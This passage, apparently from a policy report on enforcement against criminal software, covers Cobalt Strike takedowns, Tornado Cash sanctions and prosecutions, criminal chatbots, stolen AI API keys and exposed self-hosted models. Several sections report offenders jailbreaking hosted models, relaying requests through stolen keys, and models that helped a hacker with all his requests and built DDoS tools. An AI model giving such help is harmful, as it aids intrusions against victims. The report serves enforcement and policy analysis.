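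These figures are not a direct test of Fortra's. They cover 2024 and 2025, while Fortra's two years began in early 2023. Scanning companies also count servers run by licensed testers, which Fortra does not want to remove. If two-thirds of all Cobalt Strike servers were unauthorised in 2023, an 80% fall in those would have cut the total by just over half. Cobalt Strike could still have ranked first after such a fall, but an overwhelming lead in 2024 is somewhat surprising.

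Server counts are also unreliable. Elsewhere in the same report, Bridewell counts more than 6,000 Cobalt Strike addresses in 2025, which would mean little or no decline. Recorded Future attributes more than 35% of 2025's password-stealer servers to Lumma, a program that police and Microsoft disrupted that May, while Bridewell attributes 0.6% to it. Takedowns also distort the numbers, because a criminal who has to move every week uses many addresses in a year and so looks like several criminals. Others hide their servers better and drop out of the count while carrying on as before.

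Piracy of Cobalt Strike probably fell, and the shorter life of each server must have inconvenienced the people running them. But an 80% decline looks like the top of the plausible range, and part of the decline may have nothing to do with the law. Defenders have spent years learning to recognise Cobalt Strike, which gives criminals a reason to prefer less familiar tools.

### Sliver and the other substitutes

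Criminals had plenty of other tools, many of them free. The main alternative is Sliver, an open-source program that does much the same job. Bridewell reports that Sliver's share of attack-tool servers rose from about 15% in 2024 to 23.2% in 2025, but the absolute numbers do not suggest heavy displacement. In the table, the 2024 figures for Sliver and Brute Ratel, a commercial rival, are calculated from their shares of the total.

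| Tool | Servers in 2024 | Servers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All attack tools | more than 15,000 | 10,272 |
| Cobalt Strike | more than 6,000 | 3,944 |
| Sliver | about 2,250 | 2,381 |
| Brute Ratel | about 600 | 315 |

Cobalt Strike lost at least 2,000 servers and Sliver gained perhaps 130. Sliver's share grew mainly because the total shrank. On these numbers, only a small part of the lost Cobalt Strike activity moved to Sliver, although the doubts about Bridewell's count of Cobalt Strike apply here too. The fall across almost all tools may also mean that Bridewell was detecting fewer of the servers in use.

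Some smaller tools grew. Recorded Future found that RedGuard rose from about 2% to 5% of detections and Supershell from under 0.5% to more than 2%. Bridewell saw the ransomware groups Akira, Fog and Black Basta using a newer program, AdaptixC2, which had more servers than Brute Ratel in each of the last three months of 2025.

The shift matters for the law as well as for the count, because most of the twenty leading tools are wholly or partly open source and their developers let anyone copy them. Fortra could go to court as the owner of stolen software, and it had a commercial reason to pay for years of notices. Nobody has quite the same standing or motive to act over a free tool. The same is true of an AI model released under a permissive licence, where an offender's copy infringes nothing unless the licence forbids the use. Hosting companies can still close a server used for crime, but someone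 other than a vendor like Fortra has to find it.

### Leaked ransomware code

Criminals lose control of their software too. In September 2021 someone posted the source code of Babuk, a ransomware program, on a Russian-language forum. By May 2023 the security company SentinelOne had identified ten ransomware families that used Babuk's code for attacking a common type of business server. A year after the Babuk leak, a disgruntled developer leaked the program that LockBit's affiliates used to produce their ransomware. Kaspersky, another security company, later examined 396 LockBit samples and found that 312 had been made with leaked versions of that program. In 77 samples the ransom note didn't mention LockBit at all.

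Those counts are from 2023 and can only have grown, though as with Mirai, the number of samples is not the number of gangs. They still show a limit on what Operation Cronos could do in 2024, because anybody with the leaked program could keep making working ransomware without paying LockBit a share. A new gang would still need victims to trust it enough to pay.

### Why a visible server matters

Cobalt Strike was easier to police than leaked ransomware because infected computers have to contact a server that the intruder controls, and that server must accept connections from the internet. Security companies scan for such servers and can often recognise them by how they respond. They then send the address to the hosting company, which can switch the server off without anyone having to identify who rented it. Ransomware does its damage on the victim's own computers, and a leaked copy leaves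 nothing to detect until somebody uses it.

Fortra counted only the copies in use on the internet. The campaign made the stolen program harder to use, but there is no reason to think it reduced the number of copies on criminals' hard drives.

Mirai shows that being able to find the servers isn't enough by itself. Its operators also need servers to send orders to hijacked devices, and police found and seized those of Aisuru and Kimwolf. But enforcement has been less persistent than against Cobalt Strike. Fortra and its partners work through new Cobalt Strike servers week after week, whereas Aisuru had been running for over a year before the coordinated seizure. In addition, a botnet's main asset is its pool of badly secured devices, which survives the loss of any server, so the next operator can infect the same cameras and routers with a slightly different copy of the code. Makers and owners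 who secure those devices may achieve more against Mirai than the police can.

An AI model on a private computer gives investigators much less to work with than Mirai or Cobalt Strike did. It can run offline, so there is no hosting company to notify and no server for a scanner to find, unless the owner leaves one open by mistake. Its output is also hard to trace. Defenders can learn to recognise a program that thousands of criminals have copied, and Recorded Future notes that open-source malware can be easier to detect for this reason. But a model can write a different message or program each time, and usually nothing in the result identifies the copy that produced it.

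Many offenders have to rent a machine because the largest models are expensive to run, but this gives police only limited help. A Cobalt Strike server was exposed by the same connection that made it useful to the intruder, whereas a rented computer running a model for one person can sit behind a password and look like any other customer's. The hosting company knows who is paying, or at least the name they gave, but has no automatic way to tell a fraudster's model from a researcher's.

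That connection reappears when an offender uses the model for certain crimes. An intruder whose malware came from an AI model still has to control the infected computers from somewhere, so a campaign like Fortra's can reach that part of the operation. Anyone who sells access to a model has to give customers a way in, and investigators can usually find it too.

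## Sanctions on the Tornado Cash software

A campaign like Fortra's, which relies on hosting companies to switch off servers, could not shut down Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Its core is a set of smart contracts, programs stored on the Ethereum blockchain and run by the thousands of computers that maintain it. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the contracts, so nobody can now alter them or turn them off. The US Treasury sanctioned the software anyway in August 2022, and those sanctions are the closest legal precedent for sanctioning a published AI model.

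Anyone can see every payment on Ethereum. To hide the link between two addresses, a Tornado Cash user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 ETH (Ethereum's currency), into a pool of identical deposits and later withdraws it to a new address. If 1,000 people have each put 1 ETH into the pool, an observer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching a withdrawal to the right deposit, but if only one person has, the observer can match them with certainty.

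A copy of the code is much less useful than the original because it starts with an empty pool. When the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, Jerry Brito of Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, told Fortune (2022) that somebody would certainly re-release the code under a new name, but he expected "some lag in the liquidity".

### What the sanctions prohibited

Sanctions work mainly by restricting the people who would otherwise deal with the target. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block property in which a foreign person or country has an interest. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, publishes a list of blocked parties. Americans, and anyone acting within the United States, must freeze a listed party's property and stop dealing with that party. Foreign banks that knowingly provide significant services to the target can lose access to American accounts.

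U.S. Treasury (2022) justified the listing by saying that Tornado Cash had laundered more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking group. The $7 billion probably includes lawful deposits, since a Dutch court later estimated that over $2 billion was laundered, and American prosecutors put the amount at more than $1 billion.

The list included the service's website and the addresses of its contracts. Americans who used the mixer now broke the law even if they only wanted privacy. Brito pointed out that a stranger could also put someone in technical violation by sending them a few unwanted dollars from Tornado Cash.

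### The fall in use

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared weekly averages before and after the sanctions announcement. It used the public record of transactions from January 2020 to December 2023.

| Weekly average | Before sanctions | After sanctions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
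| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New deposit addresses | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New withdrawal addresses | 439 | 163 | −63% |

Activity fell immediately and was still far below its old level 16 months later. The total value of TORN, a token whose holders can vote on how the service is run, dropped by about 60% within days and did not recover. The effect was much larger and lasted much longer than that of any booter takedown.

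The study has no comparison group, though, and the sanctions were not the only possible cause of the decline. Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev, one of the developers, in the same week, and cryptocurrency prices had already fallen steeply that year. These events probably caused some of the decline, but neither is likely to explain a drop of three-quarters.

Most of the pressure came from intermediaries. The main Tornado Cash websites went offline, so users lost the easy way to reach the contracts, and some large exchanges began blocking transactions involving the listed addresses.

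The pools shrank much less than the traffic. People withdrew large sums just after the announcement, but deposits built up again during 2023. The average balance was higher after the sanctions than before in the 0.1, 1 and 10 ETH pools, and lower only in the 100 ETH pool. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that Tornado Cash remained viable as a privacy tool.

That comparison makes the pools look better than they were, because the earlier average goes back to January 2020, when the pools were almost new. After the sanctions, withdrawals exceeded deposits by an average of 34 a week, which would have removed about 2,500 deposits over 73 weeks. The total crowd was probably smaller at the end of 2023 than just before the sanctions, even if some pools had recovered fully.

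### One willing builder

A payment on Ethereum takes effect only when someone includes it in a block, a batch of transactions that the network adds to its record. Specialist firms called builders assemble most blocks, and 12 of them produced about 79% of the blocks in the study. If they had all refused Tornado Cash transactions, the contracts would have been nearly unusable.

At first several large builders kept including Tornado Cash transactions. On 17 August 2023 a federal court in Texas upheld the sanctions, and by the end of the month builders responsible for 89% of blocks had stopped. Titan Builder, which built about a tenth of all blocks, continued to include them. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so a builder of that size produces one roughly every two minutes.

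The regression results depend heavily on one holdout. With Titan and a smaller builder called Faith excluded, the share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions fell by about two-thirds after the ruling. With them included, it fell by only about an eighth, a drop barely distinguishable from chance.

Because blocks with Tornado Cash transactions earned 15–23% less in fees, Brownworth and colleagues suggest that the holdouts acted on principle. A simpler possibility is that some builders include every valid transaction unless they see a legal reason not to. The response to the court ruling fits the second explanation well.

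### Who stopped using it

The study can't distinguish lawful users from thieves, because an Ethereum address doesn't reveal its owner's identity or nationality. But an American who wanted privacy now risked prosecution for something that had been legal the day before. The United States had already sanctioned the Lazarus Group in 2019, so listing the mixer it used made its conduct no more illegal. Most likely, a larger share of lawful users than of criminals stopped using Tornado Cash.

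Laundering still became harder for thieves when lawful users left. Someone laundering 50,000 ETH through the largest pool must make 500 deposits of 100 ETH, and that pool was receiving about 160 fewer deposits a week than before. The thief therefore had to wait longer or accept a greater risk that investigators would match the deposits to withdrawals. Exchanges that refuse coins from the mixer also make it harder to cash out. That added difficulty cannot be measured from the New York Fed data.

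Criminals kept using Tornado Cash after the sanctions ended. Barrington (2026) reports in *A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash* that a thief who had been inactive for two months began sending tens of millions of dollars through it in November 2026.

### Van Loon v. Treasury

Six Ethereum users sued the Treasury a month after the listing. In 2023 a Texas court ruled against them, treating Tornado Cash as an organisation and its contracts as that organisation's property. According to the law firm BCLP, the court reasoned that token holders had an interest in the contracts because the contracts earned them fees.

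On 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury. The act lets the government block property, and the court held that unchangeable contracts are not property (Levin, McDonald and colleagues, *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*).

According to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025), the appeals judges reasoned that property is something a person can own, control and keep others from using, and that nobody can do any of these things with the contracts. They rejected the lower court's comparison to a vending machine, which makes a contract with each customer automatically, because a vending machine has an owner. They also did not defer to OFAC's broad definition of property, because the Supreme Court had ruled earlier in 2024 that judges must interpret statutes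 themselves.

The ruling did not cover contracts that somebody could still change, and the court did not decide whether OFAC could list Tornado Cash as an organisation, as the law firm Paul Hastings notes. A group that runs a service may therefore still be a lawful target even if the code it published is not.

The Treasury did not appeal. It told the Texas court in its *Notice* (2025) that it had removed Tornado Cash from the list on 21 March 2025. Its stated reason, quoted in Steptoe (2025), was a review of the "novel legal and policy issues" raised by sanctions in a changing technological setting. It then argued that the case was moot, but in April the Texas judge ruled the listing unlawful and barred OFAC from enforcing it. Coin Center's separate challenge in the Eleventh Circuit ended without a ruling, as Blockworks' *Appeals court grants motion to dismiss in Tornado Cash suit* reports,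 so courts elsewhere could still disagree.

Sanctions on one of the three founders, Roman Semenov, remained in place. They are the ordinary kind, on a person who can own things.

### Prosecuting the developers

In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Pertsev to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. According to Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024), the court found that he had developed and maintained a tool that laundered over $2 billion. The court released him from detention in early 2025 to work on his appeal. *Can Code Commit a Crime?*, by the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that opposed the sanctions, says that the appeal had no hearing date in 2026 and that supporters hoped for one in 2027.

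His lawyer, Judith de Boer, argues that the conviction makes a programmer responsible forever for what strangers do with code he can't change. The prosecution's answer depends largely on the website, which the developers could change. L33tz, in *Pertsev Appeal*, relies on one person who attended a preliminary hearing. He said that prosecutors had claimed most transactions went through the website, but that their evidence was 123 records from one intermediary in a single week, a very small sample for such an important claim. He also pointed out that users could bypass the website, so the developers could not have stopped the money by controlling the site.

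In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, the third founder, on a charge of illegal money transmission but could not agree on money laundering and sanctions evasion. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that prosecutors want to retry him on those two charges, which together carry up to 40 years in prison. Judge Katherine Polk Failla set the retrial for 26 April 2027. As of late August 2026, she had not ruled on his request for acquittal on all charges.

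Storm's lawyers rely on a 2026 Supreme Court decision that the internet provider Cox was not liable for customers who pirated music. They argue that knowing about misuse is not the same as intending it. Prosecutors reply that Storm not only wrote the program but also deployed, maintained and updated it and collected millions in fees, according to the Crypto Valley Journal. When a prosecutor suggested at the April hearing that maintaining the software could itself be a crime, Failla replied that the prosecutor had been better off before starting to talk.

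Both prosecutions depend on what the developers kept doing after publishing the software. On this theory, a company that only releases a model's weights would be harder to prosecute than one that also sells access and keeps the service running. Neither case has affected the contracts, which still work as they did in 2020.

### What would carry over to a model file

Sanctions on an AI developer would bind much the same kinds of firm as the Tornado Cash sanctions did. American cloud providers, repositories and payment companies would probably stop serving the developer quickly, and many foreign ones would follow to protect their American business. Some would go further than the law requires, because a mistake is expensive and a free model earns them little. Ordinary companies would stop using the model, much as lawful users left Tornado Cash.

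Someone who already has a copy of an AI model is less exposed to sanctions than a Tornado Cash user. Each Tornado Cash deposit and withdrawal needs a block builder to include it and leaves a public record that an exchange can check, whereas a model can run on a private computer with no third party and no such record. A mixer also gives its remaining users less privacy as others leave, while a model works equally well if only one person runs it. Sanctions on a model would therefore probably reduce criminal use by much less than the 74% fall in Tornado Cash deposits.

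Sanctions might hinder the development of future models more than the use of existing ones. A developer cut off from American cloud services, customers and investors has less money to train the next version. But offenders could switch to a similar model from another developer with almost no effort.

Identifying the target would also be harder for open models. The Treasury could list the exact address of each Tornado Cash contract, but users constantly retrain, compress and merge open models. A slightly altered file no longer matches the original, so a repository would have to decide how much a model can change before it counts as a different one.

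### Speech and informational materials

American law also limits sanctions on published code because code can be speech. In Junger v. Daley (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, since programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in Universal City Studios v. Corley, another appeals court agreed that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The order targeted what the program did, so the government needed a weaker justification than it would need to censor an opinion.

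The Treasury avoided much of this problem in September 2022 by announcing that Americans could still copy, publish, discuss and teach with the Tornado Cash source code, so long as they did not transact with the service. That distinction is much harder to draw for a model, because publishing the weights gives people the working tool. But publishing weights is less clearly an exchange of ideas than publishing source code, because weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads. Storm's defence also invoked the First Amendment in its December 2025 brief, according to Inner City Press (2026).

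A second objection is that the sanctions law bars the president from using it to regulate, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials". In 2020 two federal courts relied on this exemption to block restrictions on the video app TikTok, although those restrictions applied to the companies that hosted and distributed the app. An American who downloads weights from a Chinese repository could make a similar argument.

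The government has several replies. The exemption excludes some material under export controls, and a court might see weights as a machine component instead of information. The exemption also gives little protection to payments, investments or paid services, so sanctions on a developer's business would be easier to defend than a ban on downloading its files. Congress could also pass a new law, as it did for TikTok in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025, mainly because of concern about China's access to users' data.

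### Governments that have acted against open-weight developers

The United States has restricted at least one major developer of open-weight models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu, now called Z.ai, on its Entity List, so companies need a licence to export American technology to it. The department said Zhipu's research helped to modernise China's military. The listing did not ban downloads of Zhipu's models, and 17 months later the company published GLM-5.2. In 2026 Washington was reportedly considering trade restrictions on Moonshot AI, which could go further depending on their form.

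Other governments have restricted products from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose open models became popular in early 2025. Italy's data protection authority blocked its chatbot over the handling of personal data, and Australia and Taiwan barred its products from government devices on security grounds. These measures targeted data that users might send to China, which isn't a concern when someone runs the weights on their own machine. None of these governments cited criminal use of the models as its reason.

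## Criminal AI chatbots and the resale of stolen AI access

A criminal who doesn't want to download and run a model can pay to use someone else's. Some sellers offer chatbots advertised as free of safeguards, often built on open-weight models. Others sell stolen access to a hosted model, and a legitimate customer of the provider gets the bill. Police have more leverage over stolen access, because a reseller has nothing to sell once the provider cancels the stolen accounts. Someone who sells a chatbot built on an open-weight model still has the model after a takedown.

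Many "criminal" chatbots are hosted models sold under another name. The security company ThreatDown (2026) mapped the sites that sell them and found that most sell a mainstream model with its safeguards bypassed, resell a legitimate service at a markup, or take the money and disappear. Models that criminals trained from scratch are extremely rare. The same legitimate companies, including Google Cloud, xAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, repeatedly appeared as unwitting suppliers.

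### WormGPT and the services that took its name

WormGPT became the best-known criminal chatbot in July 2023, when the email security company SlashNext wrote about it. Its developer advertised it on HackForums, which had banned booter adverts in 2016, and charged from about €60 a month. He said he had trained it on data about malware. It was built on GPT-J, a small open-weight model that the volunteer research group EleutherAI had released in 2021. Anyone could download GPT-J for free, so customers were paying for convenience and for extra training they could not verify.

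Publicity, not a police operation, ended WormGPT within weeks. As press coverage grew, the developer began blocking some subjects, including ransomware. KrebsOnSecurity identified him in August as a 23-year-old in Portugal, and the service closed at about the same time.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) reproduces a farewell message from people who claimed to run a much-publicised criminal chatbot. The study does not name the chatbot, which also used GPT-J. The senders blamed the media and admitted that the product was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that anyone could match or beat it without paying.

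Other sellers soon reused the WormGPT name. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two services named WormGPT. One passed its customers' requests to Grok, xAI's hosted model, and the other ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. Later that year Palo Alto Networks, another security company, described a "WormGPT 4" that cost $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access.

A rival gang could not gain LockBit's record of paying affiliates just by taking its name. To buyers, however, the WormGPT name meant only that the chatbot would answer criminal questions, so any seller could use it. Fear of exposure probably stopped one developer, but the supply of such chatbots hardly depended on him.

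Police or providers might do better by going after the suppliers. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lin and colleagues that found only eight underlying services behind 212 services of this kind. The booter market also depended on a few large suppliers. A company that supplies a hosted model can cut off dozens of criminal sites at once if it can recognise them, but nobody can cut off sites this way when they run on an open-weight model.

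### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over the misuse of its Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses rent OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, the network, which the company calls Storm-2139, had creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, often at several prices, and users who made images with them. Many of the images were sexual pictures of celebrities.

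The group got into Azure with stolen API keys, which identify paying customers to a hosted service. Microsoft says the group collected login details that customers had left publicly exposed. The group's software relayed its users' requests to Azure as if they came from those customers. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants generated thousands of harmful images.

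Microsoft sued under laws against hacking, racketeering and bypassing technical protections, among others. As in the Cobalt Strike case, a civil suit let the company act before it knew who the offenders were. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the operation relied on.

Most of the defendants appeared to live outside the United States, so Microsoft had to explain why a Virginia court could hear the case. It pointed out that the group used .org and .net web addresses, which are managed by organisations based in Reston, Virginia. The group had also copied images to an Amazon server in the state. Offenders who avoided American services would have been much harder to reach through a lawsuit like this.

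After the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, members of the group began guessing who the unnamed defendants were, and several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. Others posted the lawyers' personal details and photographs online. In February Microsoft named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It dropped its claims against a person in Illinois to avoid complications if a criminal case followed, but kept the right to bring them again. It also said it was preparing criminal referrals to American and foreign authorities.

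Microsoft calls this a powerful deterrent. The mutual suspicion resembles what police tried to create among LockBit's affiliates, and one lawsuit produced it at much lower cost. But Microsoft's announcement has no count of stolen keys or abusive images before and after the seizure, so it is evidence that members were frightened, not that misuse fell. The suit also covered few of the users. According to an anonymous email to Microsoft's lawyers, one of the proxies, the programs that relay requests, had more than 3,500 users. The amended complaint lists seven and accuses only four of making harmful images.

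Users who lost access to Azure could also have easily switched to another provider using much the same software. The relay software was available in public code repositories, and some defendants had versions that worked with Google's models or those of several other companies.

The group could not copy a working key. A company can cancel a stolen key as soon as it notices the theft, and the thief then has to find another careless customer. Stolen access also leaves a victim with a bill and a reason to complain, which misuse of an open model at home rarely does. Providers could therefore keep disrupting resellers by finding and cancelling leaked keys faster, much as Fortra shortened the life of each pirated Cobalt Strike server.

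### What forum users thought of the chatbots

Hughes and colleagues studied how far AI had spread among ordinary cybercriminals. They searched for AI-related words in CrimeBB, a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, and found 97,895 threads begun between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025.

A computer model sorted the threads into 122 topics, and Hughes and colleagues tracked 11 about AI. Two researchers then analysed 3,203 threads closely. They chose 600 at random, half of them spread across the topics, and used an open-weight model running on their own equipment to select the other 2,603 as relevant to AI-assisted coding. About a fifth of the threads it selected were irrelevant, and it put almost every thread in the wrong detailed category, so the researchers ignored those categories. One of the researchers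 also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

Criminal chatbots attracted far less discussion than their press coverage suggested. Fewer than 25 threads mentioned WormGPT at any one time. Users asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking and posted conversations to show that the chatbot would talk about crime. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that the chatbots had helped beginners learn or produce working tools. Discussion of them declined from early 2024, and users turned mainly to bypassing the safeguards of mainstream models.

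Bypassing models' safeguards also became harder. From late 2024, users complained that methods were difficult to find and usually stopped working within a few days or a week. Many reported that DeepSeek's safeguards were lighter than those of the American models. Others turned to older open-weight models that they could run offline, where a method that worked once kept working. But users found these models slower and much less useful, and running them required expensive hardware.

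Hughes and colleagues conclude that determined users can get past safeguards, but that the added cost and delay keep many low-skilled offenders from working at scale. They suggest measuring changes in the safeguards' effectiveness by tracking the prices some sellers charged for AI-made sexual images that ordinary models refused to produce. A rising price would suggest that the images had become harder to make.

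Hughes and colleagues found almost no trade in guides, add-ons and services around AI agents or AI-written malware. They argue that useful criminal tools normally lead to such a trade, even if successful criminals have no reason to post about their own methods. They did find discussion of AI use in spam websites and romance scams, where AI was clearly useful, so their method can detect adoption. Their findings are good evidence about amateurs on open forums but weak evidence about professional groups, which usually talk in private.

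Free alternatives may also have hurt the market for criminal chatbots. According to Alger (2026), ThreatDown found 6,644 models on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored", which together had more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. Researchers, hobbyists and automated systems all download such models, so the download count is weak evidence of criminal use. But sellers of criminal chatbots have to compete with thousands of free models that anyone can try first.

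### Which models criminals used in 2026

The forum data don't cover the following year, when AI agents, models that run commands and act on the results, became much more capable. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike tracked 26 attackers using agents within 30 days.

In October CrowdStrike described four groups whose AI agents had made decisions and run commands during real attacks. Two had built sophisticated software to connect a model to its tools, and two used something much simpler. Geller (2026) reports in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* that the two with simpler software still broke into "numerous organizations". CrowdStrike concluded that such attacks are limited mainly by the budget for tokens, the units of text by which providers charge, rather than by engineering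 skill. If that is right, stolen access to hosted models has become more valuable, because it removes that cost.

Evidence on which models criminals use is patchy. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a China-linked spying group that used DeepSeek and another commercial model with ARTEX, an AI-driven attack tool. DeepSeek sells hosted access but also publishes weights, so an attacker it banned could run a similar model elsewhere. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) reports that an unidentified attacker used ARTEX to steal data from South Korean financial firms. Spies may have more money and skill than criminals, but the South Korean case suggests ARTEX was not limited to one group.

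Sometimes investigators can't identify the model. In September 2026 an affiliate of the ransomware gang 3AM broke into a British school network and used ordinary Windows tools to reach other schools. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, an investigation for the security company Bitdefender, Baciu infers from the timing that a person chose the main steps and a model handled the retries. When a command failed, a new version followed within 40 to 101 seconds, whether the change was small or a complete rewrite, but a new task took minutes to begin. Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's computer, so it could not tell which model the attacker used or whether it was hosted.

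Better evidence comes from criminals who accidentally exposed logs of their conversations with AI coding tools, which the research group Cisco Talos collected. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), most of the models were closed, and most users got what they wanted despite the safeguards, without any sophisticated technique. One person with little understanding of programming had a model build tools for DDoS attacks and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model began to resist only after it had supplied the basic tools.

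Lawfare describes a hacker who held more than 1,000 sessions with hosted models. GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, so fewer than 1% of the sessions were flagged. The hacker eventually got help with all his requests.

These findings contrast with the frustration on the forums, but they concern a different group of people. Forum users included many beginners, who often wanted a chatbot to do the whole job. Cisco Talos also found that novices got limited results, while skilled users built sophisticated tools. People who gave up after a few refusals probably also left shorter logs, or none worth collecting. Safeguards may therefore discourage casual offenders while doing little to stop those who already know how to break into a network. The newer evidence weakens the case for relying on safeguards against these skilled offenders, who each do more damage.

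The logs probably overrepresent criminals who prefer hosted models, because Cisco Talos drew on tools such as Claude Code and Codex, which record conversations on the user's machine. Someone running an open model through less familiar software is less likely to appear in the logs. Even so, many criminals chose hosted models when free ones were available. The simplest explanation is that the hosted models did the work better or with less trouble.

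### What hosted models give investigators

A hosted provider can help investigators even when its safeguards fail. The hacker in the case Lawfare described got past almost every check, but his provider may still have had a record of his requests. If an account is stolen, the record leads first to the victim, but it can also show when the requests were made and from which internet addresses. Hughes and colleagues note that police could use chatbots to monitor criminal use.

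A ransomware victim may not discover a break-in for weeks, so a retention period like Anthropic's 30 days for Fable 5 could run out before police have identified the provider. Longer retention would help police, but it would also expose ordinary customers' private conversations.

Providers also struggle to recognise crime as it happens. Intruders and security testers ask for much of the same help, and Lawfare's example shows that a model often cannot tell them apart without further context. Checking customers' identities may work better than judging each request, but a thief using a stolen key would also pass that check.

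Closing an account does little to hinder an offender who can buy a replacement cheaply. Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in resold chatbot accounts, and users also asked for help with evading bans. Banning an account is therefore more like seizing a booter's web address than arresting its operator. Bans would be more effective if providers could use payment details or patterns of use to link new accounts to people they had already removed.

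This leverage depends on where the provider is. American and British police can expect an American company to respond to a valid legal request, but they may get much less cooperation from a Chinese one.

### Self-hosted models left open to the internet

A third source of computing power is other people's computers, which offenders can use without a criminal seller or a stolen account. Many people run open-weight models with Ollama, a free program that makes a model available only on the owner's computer unless the owner changes a setting. Thousands of owners have changed it and left their models open to strangers. Offenders can use these models for free while the owners pay for the electricity.

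SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study by researchers from the security companies SentinelOne and Censys, found 175,108 such machines in 130 countries by scanning the internet over 293 days in 2025. More than a third appeared only once, while about 23,000 were online persistently and accounted for most of the observations. Nearly half of all the machines advertised that their models could use tools, for example to run code or connect to other software.

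At least 201 machines, about one in 900, had standard instructions that explicitly removed the model's safeguards. The true number is probably higher because the researchers could see only some machines' instructions. Both figures measure exposure, not crime. The researchers didn't establish how many strangers had used the models or what for, and some owners may have opened their models to others on purpose.

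Nobody could shut this network down centrally. Cloud companies can disable machines they host, but many of the exposed machines were on home or small business connections, where no security team has authority over them. The researchers could not identify the type of network for 16–19% of the exposed machines, depending on the classification method. Police could ask internet companies to warn owners, but each owner could secure only their own machine.

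The machines are less useful to criminals than one might expect from their number, because many ran fairly small models. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and smaller models were nearly as common, while the strongest open models are far larger. An offender could use a small model to write spam or phishing messages, but would probably prefer a hosted model for a complicated break-in.

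### If open models matched hosted ones

How much safeguards delay offenders depends on how much worse the alternatives are. Cisco Talos watched one offender abandon a model that refused a request and finish the job with an uncensored one. Today that switch can mean weaker results, but if open models were as capable as hosted ones, a refusal would be only a minor inconvenience.

That point may be close for the largest models, since the AI Security Institute estimates that they are only months behind on hacking tasks. The small models that an offender can run at home are further behind. The forum users who complained about offline models in 2025 may therefore be able to use a powerful model through an inference provider well before they can run one on their own graphics cards.

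Resellers of stolen access would survive such a change. Large open models are expensive to run, so criminals would still want somebody else to pay, and a stolen API key for an inference provider or a cloud account would serve as well as one for ChatGPT. The thefts would still leave victims with large bills, and companies could still cancel the keys. But no company would control the model itself. A user Anthropic bans from Claude needs another account with Anthropic or with a company that resells its models, while a user banned by one inference provider can get the same open model from a competitor that day.

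If free models gave equally good results, sellers of criminal chatbots would have less to offer, and police would gain little by shutting them down. Inference providers would be a better target, because there are far fewer of them than offenders and they need expensive hardware, payment services and paying customers. Most of them probably have legitimate business to protect and would cooperate. But offenders would need only one provider that ignored abuse reports, and it would be as useful to them as a bulletproof host is now.

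## Arrests for AI-generated child sexual abuse material

When an offender makes abuse images of children at home for private use, police have no service to seize or payment to trace, so enforcement consists largely of identifying suspects, searching their homes and charging them with making, sharing or possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Many courts and police forces now prefer this term to "child pornography".

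In a technical note sent to EU governments in March, Europol (2026) attributed the rapid change in crime involving AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) mainly to better open base models, the general-purpose models that offenders adapt. The note also describes a dark-web forum devoted entirely to AI-generated CSAM, which had more than 165,000 registered accounts on 6 March 2026. One person can register several accounts, so the forum has fewer members than accounts, but nobody outside it knows how many.

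Members of these forums advise each other to work only on private computers. Cisco Talos found nearly the opposite among hackers, most of whom used closed models even though free ones were available. The most likely reason for the difference is that a hosted provider can report a user to the police, and the penalties for this offence are severe. Monitoring of hosted models helps investigators, but it has probably pushed some of these offenders towards models that nobody monitors.

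### Operation Cumberland

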